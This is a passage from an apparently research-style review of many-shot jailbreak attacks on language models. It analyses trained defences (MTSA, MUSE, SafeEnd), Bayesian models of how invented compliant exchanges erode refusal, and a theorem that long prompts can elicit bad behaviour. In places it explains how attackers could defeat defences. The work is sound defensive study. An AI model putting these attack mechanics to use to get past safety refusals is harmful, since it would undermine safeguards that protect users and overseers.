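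Activation consistency acts at the same markers, and Shah and colleagues found that it also produces recovery. They replaced each trained model's reasoning with the untrained model's reasoning in favour of complying. After activation training, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models given output training complied. Qwen3-8B refused all 82 prompts even when its response already contained the first sentence of a compliant answer. None of its training examples contained reasoning in favour of complying.

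These tests all concern text inside a single reply. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, which used recovery replies after invented exchanges, is still the only version of the idea with results plotted against the number of shots.

### Training on whole conversations

Multi-turn safety training has the model talk with an attacker and learn from how the conversation ends. In Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, the attacker is another language model, which plans each message before sending it, and conversations last up to five rounds. Both models train in alternation for three iterations. At a given point s in a conversation, the model under training produces two possible replies, r and r′. The method plays the conversation on from each and obtains final rewards R and R′, which combine safety and helpfulness. The loss is

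{(1/η) · [log(π_new(r | s)/π_old(r | s)) − log(π_new(r′ | s)/π_old(r′ | s))] − (R − R′)}²

where η controls how far the model may move in one iteration. (The printed formula squares only the difference in rewards, but the text describes a least-squares problem, so this seems to be a misprint.) The loss raises the probability of an early reply if the conversation that follows ends well.

A model trained this way can resist an attack without discounting any evidence, because if it refuses in the first round, its own concessions never build up in the context. Refusing early doesn't help in a many-shot attack, where the attacker has written all the concessions in advance.

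Guo, Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and report better safety in both single requests and conversations, without more needless refusals. *MUSE* (2025) uses tree search over possible continuations of a conversation to find attacks, then trains models on the results with DPO. After training, MUSE's attack still succeeded 1.5%, 5.5% and 47.5% of the time on three models.

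Chen and colleagues tested two trained defences, MTSA and MUSE, against 32-shot attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, MTSA lowered the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.5%, and MUSE lowered it to 14.5%. Because these results cover only one number of shots, they don't show how the success rate changes as shots are added.

Their other measurements suggest that the reduction in compliance comes at least partly from a lower starting point. MUSE reduced Llama's log-odds of complying by 1.7 on the many-shot attack and by 1.5 to 2.0 on three other attacks that build up context in different ways. On a second set of requests, it reduced them by 2.0 on the many-shot attack and by 2.5 to 3.7 on the others. MUSE also made Llama refuse 28.0% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in XSTest, up from 9.0%. These prompts contain no invented exchanges, yet the log-odds of refusing rose by 1.4. A general shift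 towards refusal of that size would explain most of the reduction on the first set of requests, but a smaller part of it on the second. The match is looser for Qwen, whose log-odds of refusing rose by 0.4 on XSTest and by 2.1 on another set of harmless prompts.

Both defences also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 78.1% to 74.8% with MTSA and to 75.8% with MUSE. Chen and colleagues give no figures for needless refusals after MTSA, so they neither confirm nor contradict the original paper on that point.

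### Refusal over ten rounds

A real conversation can also strengthen a refusal. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations in which an attacker model had up to ten rounds to get a harmful answer from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. Four ended in a harmful answer, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the replies varied at first, then settled into refusal by rounds six to ten.

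The Bayesian account predicts this pattern without any special training. Each refusal in the conversation is evidence that the assistant refuses, so it lowers the log-odds of complying in the next round. In a many-shot attack, the earlier turns show an assistant complying, which raises those log-odds. A model can therefore keep refusing throughout a long argument but comply after a long list of invented exchanges.

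The study is too small to establish the pattern. It ran one conversation per pairing of model and request, and each conversation stopped once the model gave a harmful answer, so only the more resistant cases reached the later rounds. The attacker may also have weakened, since in earlier, longer trials it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking the other model for its insights. Replacing the model's past refusals with neutral replies of the same length would show how much of the persistence comes from the refusals.

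## Can a Bayesian learner be trained to discount evidence?

Fine-tuning on recovery replies seems to have flattened the attack slopes of a small Llama model. If so, safety training can do more than lower a prior, which is all that Arora and colleagues thought instruction tuning did. A model with a flatter slope may still be following Bayes' rule. The rule fixes how a learner combines a prior with a likelihood ratio, but not the size of that ratio, which depends on what the learner expects different writers to produce. Training can change those expectations. Similarly, a reader who finds out that a newspaper invents its stories is right to give the next story less weight.

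A learner could come to discount examples in several ways, each producing a different curve. No published paper appears to derive these curves for safety training, so the calculations here are original, except for the formulas credited to named works, and they use invented numbers.

They all concern the same attack, in which every example in the prompt shows the bad answer to a yes/no question. A bad persona gives the bad answer with probability 0.9, and an ordinary assistant gives it with probability 0.1. The log-odds of the bad persona start at −10. Without discounting, each example adds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, so the bad persona becomes more probable than the ordinary assistant after the fifth example. For simplicity, the log-odds of the bad persona are also used as the log-odds that the next answer is bad, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

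### A lower prior or weaker evidence

If training only lowers the prior, say from −10 to −20, the line keeps its slope and crosses zero at the tenth shot instead of the fifth. Steering vectors of moderate strength had this kind of effect.

Tempering instead multiplies the evidence by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

log-odds = b + λ · N · log(0.9/0.1)

With λ = 0.25, each shot adds 0.55, and the crossover moves to the nineteenth shot. The efficiency coefficient K in Arora and colleagues' law is a factor of this kind. Bigelow and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood by N^(−α), which shrinks as the prompt grows. At 100 shots and α = 0.5, λ is 0.1.

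As with α, this discount fits Bayes' rule only if the examples overlap. If every example came in four near-identical copies, N examples would contain N/4 independent pieces of evidence, and λ = 0.25 would be correct. A single attacker writing hundreds of exchanges for one purpose will repeat himself, so some tempering is reasonable.

A λ that applied to all text would also slow learning from harmless examples. The fine-tuned Llama model's performance on the parity task did not change, which is some evidence against a uniform λ. To discount selectively, a model would need a basis for treating one text differently from another, such as doubt about where a text came from.

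### Examples that may be forged

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, stresses that how a fact should change our beliefs depends on how we acquired it. In his toy problem, one box holds only white balls and another holds one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball multiplies the odds in favour of the first box by 13. He then adds witnesses who report the colour and may be wrong. If a witness says "white" without looking half the time and reports the colour correctly otherwise, the same arithmetic shows that a report of "white" multiplies the odds by only 1.86.

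In a many-shot attack, let r be the probability that an example is genuine evidence about the assistant. Otherwise a forger wrote it, and the forger imitates the bad persona whatever the assistant is really like. If r applies to each example separately, the two probabilities of a bad answer are

under the bad persona: r · 0.9 + (1 − r) · 0.9 = 0.9

under the ordinary assistant: r · 0.1 + (1 − r) · 0.9

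With r = 0.5, the second probability is 0.5, so each shot adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats instead of 2.20. Reaching even odds then takes about 17 shots, compared with about 107 at r = 0.1 and about 1,120 at r = 0.01. With more doubt, meaning a lower r, each shot adds less evidence, but the total keeps growing as long as r is above zero.

This curve looks like the one for tempering, but doubt and tempering respond differently to stronger examples. If the ordinary assistant gave the bad answer once in a thousand times, an undiscounted example would add 6.80. Tempering with λ = 0.25 would reduce that to 1.70, and doubt with r = 0.5 would reduce it to 0.69. Under doubt, no single example can add more than log(1/(1 − r)), however extreme it is. Researchers could therefore tell the two apart by comparing the effects of mild and extreme examples.

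Drawing r anew for each example treats the examples as independent witnesses. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models such witnesses as better than randomizers but worse than truth-tellers, and assumes that no report affects another. That model suits examples from many unconnected people better than it suits an attack, in which one person usually writes the whole prompt. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) consider a case closer to an attack, in which the same instrument, which may be unreliable, is used for repeated measurements.

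With a single source, either all the examples are genuine or none are. The likelihood ratio after N shots is

1 / (r · 9^(−N) + 1 − r)

As N grows, the term with 9^(−N) vanishes, so the total evidence can't exceed log(1/(1 − r)). At r = 0.99, that limit is 4.6 nats. The first three examples provide nearly all of it, and the log-odds then level off at −5.4, a probability of 0.45%, however long the prompt becomes. Although the learner starts out 99% sure that the transcript is genuine, no number of such examples can overcome its prior. With prior log-odds of −10, even a 1 in 22,000 initial probability that the transcript isn't genuine would keep the log-odds from rising above zero.

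So little suspicion should be enough, yet untrained models give in, possibly because they suspect a forgery but expect it to continue. In ordinary text, an invented dialogue usually goes on as it began, so a model may be certain that someone made up the exchanges and still write the next one in the same style. The limit protects a model only if it expects someone other than the forger to write the next answer. Ackerman and Panickssery's training examples teach models to expect this, because in each attack the real assistant's reply departs from the pattern of the invented ones.

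The limit also depends on how well the forger imitates the persona. Suppose the learner expects a forger to show the bad answer only 80% of the time. A long run of bad answers then looks more like the real persona than a forgery, and each further shot adds log(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, to the log-odds. Even with a single source and r = 0.99, the log-odds reach zero at about 46 shots.

### When more examples make the bad answer less likely

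A forger who is more consistent than the real persona has the opposite effect. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is, before any testing, equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But one pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element during production, and those pots test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin.

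The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. Further positive tests lower it to about 62% after twenty and eventually back to 50%, because a long unbroken run is more typical of the added element, which is no evidence of origin, than of an ordinary British pot. In the same way, if a single suspected forger shows the bad answer 95% of the time, the examples in the attack add at most 4.4 to the log-odds (again with r = 0.99). Their contribution shrinks to 2.0 at 50 shots and 0.4 at 100, as the log-odds return toward −10.

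They can fall below −10 if the forgery is itself a reason to refuse. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80% instead of 50%. For an assistant, the equivalent is a third hypothesis: this is an attack, so refuse. Let w_c, w_o and w_a be the prior probabilities of the bad persona, the ordinary assistant and the attack. If an attack shows the bad answer 95% of the time, then

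log-odds of the bad persona = log(w_c · 0.9^N) − log(w_o · 0.1^N + w_a · 0.95^N)

With w_a = 0.1%, the log-odds rise from −10 to −3.4 at five shots, because the first few examples mainly rule out the ordinary assistant. After that, each shot lowers the log-odds by about 0.05, and from 128 shots on they are below their starting point. If the attack hypothesis predicted the examples only as well as the persona does, the log-odds would level off near −3.1. If it predicted the examples less well, at 80%, the log-odds would keep rising and reach zero at about 26 shots.

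The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument about extrasensory perception in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter of his textbook. A reader who finds deception more plausible than telepathy will take sensational results as evidence of deception.

An attack hypothesis may well predict long attacks better than the bad persona does. Honest conversations almost never contain fifty harmful requests in a row, each with a willing answer, so the length and uniformity of the run are signs of an attack. The hypothesis also needn't lead the model to discount the moderator's labelled comments, because they don't show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

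The table gives the log-odds of the bad persona for each kind of discount.

| Model | 0 shots | 5 shots | 20 shots | 100 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −10 | +1.0 | +33.9 | +209.7 |
| Prior lowered to −20 | −20 | −9.0 | +23.9 | +199.7 |
| Tempering, λ = 0.25 | −10 | −7.3 | +1.0 | +44.9 |
| Doubt about each example, r = 0.5 | −10 | −7.1 | +1.8 | +48.8 |
| One doubtful source, r = 0.99 | −10 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
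| Attack hypothesis, w_a = 0.1% | −10 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −8.5 |

### Which curves match the fine-tuned model?

The fine-tuned model's slope was flat or positive on three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four test sets. The nearly flat lines on Harmful3 and the insults look most like what we would see if the model treated all the examples as coming from a single doubtful source, and their effect had reached its limit. Tempering or doubt about each example could also produce these lines, but only with λ or r close to zero. Some slope remained on Harmful1, which would fit partial tempering, partial doubt about each example, or a single doubtful source whose imitation is slightly imperfect.

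The rise in NLL on Harmful2 is more informative because neither a lower prior nor tempering can produce it. Unless the wording of the answers causes the rise, it suggests an attack hypothesis or a suspected forger who is more consistent than the persona.

Both of these explanations also predict that the first few shots help the attacker before later ones stop helping. There is weak evidence of this in the judges' verdicts. On Harmful3 with real role markers, the judges accepted 99% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's replies with no shots, 92% to 93% with 4 shots and 96% with 28. The early drop would be unlikely by chance if this were the only test set, but the other three show nothing similar, and the recovery from 4 to 28 shots is well within the margin of error. Sampling thousands of replies at each number of shots from 0 to 10 would settle the question and take little compute.

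A curve that is flat or falling up to 48 shots could still rise later. Gunn and colleagues describe a version of the pot problem in which the test remains slightly informative even when the maker has added the element. The probability of a British origin first rises, then falls towards 50% as contamination becomes the likely explanation. It then rises again towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulates. A model that treated an attack as likely, but still treated the examples as weak evidence about itself, would produce a curve of the same shape.

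### Can a long enough prompt always win?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that seems to rule out any lasting defence. In short, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts make it more likely. The full theorem needs further assumptions.

It treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

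P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad part has an average score of g or lower, with g below zero, after every possible prompt. They also assume that a prompt can distinguish the two parts. If the bad part writes the text, each new sentence must favour it over the good part by more than d nats on average, however much text has gone before. (The paper's symbols for w, d and g are α, β and γ.) Then for any small ε, some prompt of

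(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below g + ε.

The proof resembles the arithmetic of a many-shot attack. Because sentences from the bad part gain more than d nats each on average, at least one sequence of n sentences gains more than n · d. With that sequence in its context, the model's average score differs from the bad part's by at most 2 · (1 − w)/w · P_good/P_bad, where P_good and P_bad are the probabilities that the good and bad parts assign to the sequence. At the stated length, this difference is smaller than ε.

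For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. In a test, Llama 2 13B chat lost the trait under study after about as many sentences as the estimates implied. However, nobody can extract the true bad part of a model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour.

The same method gave a d about five times larger for a model with RLHF than for a pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour less probable but easier to distinguish. In Bayesian terms, safety training would lower the prior on bad behaviour but increase the weight of each example, which is the opposite of discounting the evidence. The conjecture rests on rough fits to a few short sequences.

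Three extensions calculate how much longer an attack must be to overcome common defences. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the necessary attack in proportion to the prompt's length. Choosing the best of n replies adds only (log n)/d sentences. In a real conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to offset them.

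The theorem assumes that a prompt can distinguish the two parts, but the gain from each sentence doesn't have to be constant. An appendix allows it to shrink as d/n^η, where n is the length of the text so far and η is below 1. The total gain then grows as n^(1−η), the same form as the sub-linear evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, and still has no upper limit. The theorem fails if the gains shrink so quickly that their total stays finite.

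Lowering the prior doesn't achieve this, because a reduction of 10 nats adds only 10/d sentences to the required prompt. Tempering by a fixed λ doesn't achieve it either. A tempered learner departs from Bayes' rule, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but by the same reasoning the required prompt becomes 1/λ times as long. Doubting each example separately reduces d but leaves it above zero.

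A single doubtful source is an exception, provided that the suspected forger imitates the bad persona exactly. In that case, no text can be more than 1/(1 − r) times as probable under the bad persona as under the ordinary assistant. As the learner comes to suspect a forgery, the bad persona and the ordinary assistant come to predict the same next example, so further examples no longer distinguish them.

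The attack hypothesis only partly protects the model. It belongs to the good part of the mixture because it leads to a refusal, and it outweighs the bad persona when every answer in the prompt is bad. But the theorem lets the attacker use any prompt, and no hypothesis predicts the bad persona's text better, on average, than the persona itself. In the example above, the persona gives a good answer one time in ten, whereas the attack hypothesis puts the rate at one in twenty. A prompt with the persona's own mix of answers would favour the persona by about 0.02 nats per example, enough to reach even odds after about 150 examples. To prevent this, the model would have to assign some probability to an attacker who imitates the persona perfectly, and refuse in that case too. It would have to do the same for every bad behaviour an attacker might demonstrate, including those that never appeared in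 its training.

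## Do the results favour the Bayesian account over its rivals?

The Bayesian account predicts that a behaviour becomes more likely as examples of it accumulate, but so do its rivals. Tests for behaviour inconsistent with Bayes' rule are more informative. For instance, the order of interchangeable examples should not affect the answer under Bayes' rule, but it often does in language models. Bayes' rule is therefore at best an approximation to what they do. The main rival, which treats examples in a prompt as small training steps, has even less direct support.

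### Several laws fit the same curves

The Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues clearly beat its rivals in one test, predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. On their small networks, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve, and the bounded power law did worst. But these networks were trained on text from five hidden sources, which is exactly the situation the Bayesian law assumes. The logistic curve and the bounded power law also had 20 adjustable constants, compared with 16 for the Bayesian law and 15 for the power law, so they could fit noise more easily.

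The advantage disappears on real instruction-tuned models, where all four laws fitted about equally well. The only statistically significant difference between the Bayesian law and a rival favoured the logistic curve.

A better fit for the logistic curve wouldn't refute Bayes' rule either. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the logistic curve adds the same amount to the log-odds each time the number of examples doubles. A Bayesian choosing between two fixed personas adds the same amount with every example. But a Bayesian who starts with no view about how often an assistant misbehaves, and estimates that rate from the prompt, has log-odds of log(N + 1) after N bad answers in a row. That is 1.1 after 2 examples and 4.6 after 100, so each doubling adds about 0.7, much as on the logistic curve. The curve's shape is therefore better evidence of which hypotheses a learner is considering than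 of whether it follows Bayes' rule.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

Examples are exchangeable if a learner considers every ordering of them equally probable. Shuffling exchangeable examples can't change a Bayesian's prediction, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any learner that treats a sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as some Bayesian.

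Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

P(observation n+1 is z | first n observations) = P(observation n+k is z | first n observations)

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and then generates more. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the chance of heads, averaged over many continuations, should be the same on toss 51 as on toss 75. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a model to generate the rest. If the model lacks this property, the predicted outcome can depend on which patient it generates first.

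Falck and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and compared each with the range expected of a Bayesian. When the models generated 25 coin tosses, most stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more fell outside it. In the main test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. On records of patients' symptoms written as text, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

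This is good evidence against exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but weaker evidence about many-shot attacks. The models drifted while continuing their own output, whereas in an attack the attacker writes the exchanges. Small errors also build up in generated text. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. A Bayesian who thinks the coin might be swapped partway through doesn't regard the tosses as exchangeable, so the property need not hold for them. Ordinary documents change as they go along, so a model trained on them could reasonably expect such changes.

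GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning may be the reason. If so, post-training can make a model less Bayesian. It may also be possible to correct this departure from Bayesian behaviour. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the test and reports that stabilising a model's predictions makes them coherent in the sense the property requires.

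Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that order effects don't simply refute the Bayesian account. They measure how much predictive accuracy a model loses by departing from a Bayesian predictor. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially after few observations. Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effects to the positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer's input. A model could thus be nearly Bayesian on average over many orderings and still respond wrongly to a particular one. Being nearly Bayesian on average therefore offers limited reassurance about attacks, because an attacker can choose the ordering.

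### A coin that changes halfway

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports findings closer to those of Falck and colleagues than its title suggests. Gupta and colleagues first measured each model's prior with 50 wordings of a prompt about a coin toss, and found that every model favoured heads. When told how biased the coin was, base models usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing them example tosses worked better. Three tosses improved their predictions considerably, though even a hundred didn't make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

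The researchers then used a sequence of 100 tosses in which heads had a probability of 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. A standard Bayesian keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, including a few imaginary tosses that represent the prior. Gupta and colleagues added a retention factor d that shrinks both counts before each new toss:

heads count = d × heads count + 1 if the toss is heads (otherwise + 0), and likewise for tails

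With d = 1, this is the standard rule. (The paper writes γ for d.) A value of d below 1 fitted the models' predictions much better, which means that older tosses counted for less. The table shows the fitted values for the three models that have both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

| Model | d, base | d, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
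| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

With a discount factor of 0.88, a toss twenty places back counts about 8% as much as the latest one. With a factor of 0.47, a toss only four places back counts less than 5% as much. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor, but it rose in one of the three pairs.

The results support an approximately Bayesian process with a prior and updates, but not one that weighs all tosses equally. Forgetting would also weaken a safety-trained prior, because the factor d shrinks the imaginary tosses that make up the prior along with the real ones. In a long run of heads, the formula implies that the log-odds of another head rise by −log d per toss, or 0.13 for the base Llama model and 0.76 for its instruction-tuned version. Nobody has tested this on refusals, but if invented exchanges worked the same way, instruction tuning would have made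 Llama much more responsive to a uniform attack.

However, a single retention factor can't describe even the coin tosses. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar sequence, and the predictions of three models depended far more on the last fifty tosses than on the first fifty. But when they added 16 new outcomes to the end of a line of 64, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions didn't change. The predictions did change when the same outcomes were on a separate line, a difference that weighting by recency alone can't explain.

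### Do examples work like training steps?

According to the main rival view, a prompt full of examples changes a model's behaviour much as brief fine-tuning on them would. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to many-shot attacks. Their argument is partly exact algebra and partly approximation.

The algebra concerns one layer of a network. Let W be the layer's weights, A its input without some piece of context, and ΔA the change in that input when the context is present. Then the layer gives the same output with the context as a layer with these altered weights gives without it:

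W′ = W + (W·ΔA)·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

With single numbers, take W = 2, A = 3 and ΔA = 1. The layer outputs 2 × 4 = 8 with the context, and would need a weight of 8/3 to output 8 without it. We can therefore describe the effect of any context, harmful or not, on a layer as a change of weights, but this doesn't show that the change resembles a training step.

To reach that conclusion, Chen and colleagues write the model's activation after N harmful examples as the activation it would have after a step of gradient descent on them. Gradient descent is the usual training procedure, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. They then keep only the first-order term, which gives

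change in activation ≈ −(η/N) × sum over the examples of ∇Z·∇L

where η is the step size, ∇L is the direction in which an example's error rises fastest, and ∇Z describes how the activation responds to the weights. Chen and colleagues call this a proof that examples act like training steps, but the derivation assumes the equivalence at the outset. The first-order approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and going from refusal to compliance is probably not a small one. Their own section on limitations acknowledges that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture, of how models choose their words and of safety training.

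The formula also divides the sum by N, so N similar examples have the same effect as one. It therefore can't explain why longer attacks work better unless the step size grows with N.

A harmful request's internal representation drifts towards the benign region, which fits both accounts. The drift could come from training-like steps adding up, or it could reflect a change in log-odds that the model represents along one direction, as Bigelow and colleagues assume in their account of steering.

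### One refusal in three places

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds one invented exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They varied the position of this exchange in 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two collections of harmful requests.

| Position of the refusal | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
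| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

If a Bayesian treats the examples as exchangeable, one refusal should lower the log-odds of complying by the same amount in every position. On HarmBench, a refusal lowered them by 0.2 at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 at the end. The Bayesian account can explain this only with an added assumption, such as forgetting or a belief that the assistant's character may change during the conversation.

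The first-order formula also fails to explain this result, because a sum doesn't depend on order either. Chen and colleagues attribute SafeEnd's success to an unusually large gradient from the refusal, but a large gradient should help at the start of the prompt too. Training steps taken one after another would explain the results better. A model that already expects a refusal has almost nothing to learn from one, so a refusal at the start would barely change it. After several harmful examples, the refusal would be more surprising and cause a larger correction. This matches the difference between placing the refusal at the start and placing it in the middle.

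The rates in the last row may be very low simply because the prompt no longer ends with the harmful request, so the model may not be answering that request at all. Llama processes text in one direction, so an exchange placed after the request can affect only later tokens. It can't pull the request's own representation back towards refusal, which Chen and colleagues' explanation requires it to do. The start and middle positions make a fairer comparison because the request comes last in both.

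The results for longer attacks do not settle the question. With SafeEnd, the attack success rate stayed low from 32 to 256 shots, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was at most 3.5%. A single refusal could keep the rate this low even against 256 harmful examples by subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds of complying, because without SafeEnd, Qwen's log-odds rose by only about 0.8 over this range. If the rate with SafeEnd was 3.5% at 256 shots, a fixed subtraction would put it at about 1.5% at 32 shots, which is also within the reported limit.

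In simple regression problems, suitable gradient descent arrives at the Bayesian estimate, so evidence for either account can also be evidence for the other.

### The same prediction with different evidence behind it

Li and colleagues divide a Bayesian's belief into its content, which is the current prediction, and its weight, which is the amount of evidence behind it. The weight determines how far new observations will change the prediction, and they measure it in new tosses. For an ideal observer, a one-line summary of the counts from 64 tosses should weigh as much as the full record. In all nine models, records of 64 tosses weighed less than 64 new tosses, but the weight of summaries ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

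Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't require measuring weights. For six of the models, they selected cases in which the model gave nearly the same estimate after a record as after a summary, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record. Only inQwen3-32B did it move about equally far after both, and this happened only when the model was asked about the next toss.

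Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the weight of their evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. As this proposal predicts, three models that wrote out the counts in their reasoning before answering gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67. If the proposal is correct, a model's predictions may look Bayesian even though the model does not store a Bayesian's full belief.

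Models' stated positions and actions can also change at different rates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate moral and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%, while the corresponding figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 24.9% and 40.0%. A single belief could still underlie both what a model says and what it does if the two have different thresholds for changing, so this is weaker evidence against a shared belief than the coin tosses.

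### Can training change the weight without the content?

Steering can change content without giving it a normal weight. In two small models, 16 new tosses removed most of the effect of a vector applied only once. Li and colleagues also tried to add weight directly, by taking the difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses and adding it to the short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted for 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one.

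*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* provides the best evidence that training can change how far models update. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model to estimate the probability that biological hypotheses were true, penalising the squared error of each estimate. They compared how much the evidence really changed the odds of a hypothesis being true with how much the model updated. A ratio of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower ratio means they are too large. Training raised the ratio from 0.13 to 0.89.

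Training may have made the updates smaller, better directed or both, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that training reduced the weight of evidence. But accurate predictions didn't always come with well-sized updates. Another version of the trained model made the most accurate predictions, yet its ratio was only 0.41.

Training also brought the model closer to Bayes' rule, under which one supporting and one opposing result should together shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate shifts. The model's combined shift typically differed from that sum by a factor of 5.7 in the odds before training, and by less than 1.3 afterwards. Training can therefore strengthen Bayesian behaviour, which may also be part of how pretrained models work.

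Ordinary refusal training may not determine how much weight a model gives to evidence in its context. Two models can refuse equally often on short prompts but need very different numbers of invented exchanges to change their answer, and a reward based only on short prompts can't distinguish them. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about belief states in general. If the reward doesn't depend on a distinction, it doesn't determine whether training preserves that distinction, but a penalty for departing from the original model tends to protect the distinctions that model makes. Its experiments used small models and artificial sequences, so the size of the effect in normal post-training is unknown.

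### Tests that could separate the accounts

Li and colleagues suggest comparing two models that make the same prediction after fine-tuning, one trained on examples that resemble evidence and the other trained directly on the target probability. For refusals, one copy of a model could train on recovery replies after invented exchanges and the other on plain requests alone. Both copies would need the same log-odds on an empty prompt, which is easiest to check with yes/no questions about personality. If the same invented exchanges then shifted the two copies' log-odds at different rates, training would have changed the weight of evidence separately from the prior.

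Moving a single refusal within a long attack could distinguish between the other accounts. Each prompt should end with the request being tested and have a matching prompt without the refusal, so that the difference in log-odds measures the refusal's effect. Researchers could independently vary the number of harmful exchanges before and after the refusal.

| Account | More exchanges before the refusal | More exchanges after the refusal |
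|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with exchangeable examples | Same effect | Same effect |
| Discounted evidence, with older examples counting less | Same effect | Weaker effect |
| First-order sum of training steps | Same effect | Same effect |
| Training steps taken in sequence | Stronger effect | Weaker effect near the crossover point |

Repeating this before and after training on many-shot attacks would show whether the training changed how a model combines examples or only the numbers it combines. The first and third accounts make the same predictions here, so separating them requires fine-tuning. Researchers could train a copy of the model on the same exchanges and record how its log-odds change on many unrelated requests. If examples in a prompt act like training steps, putting the exchanges in the prompt should change the log-odds on those requests in the same proportions.
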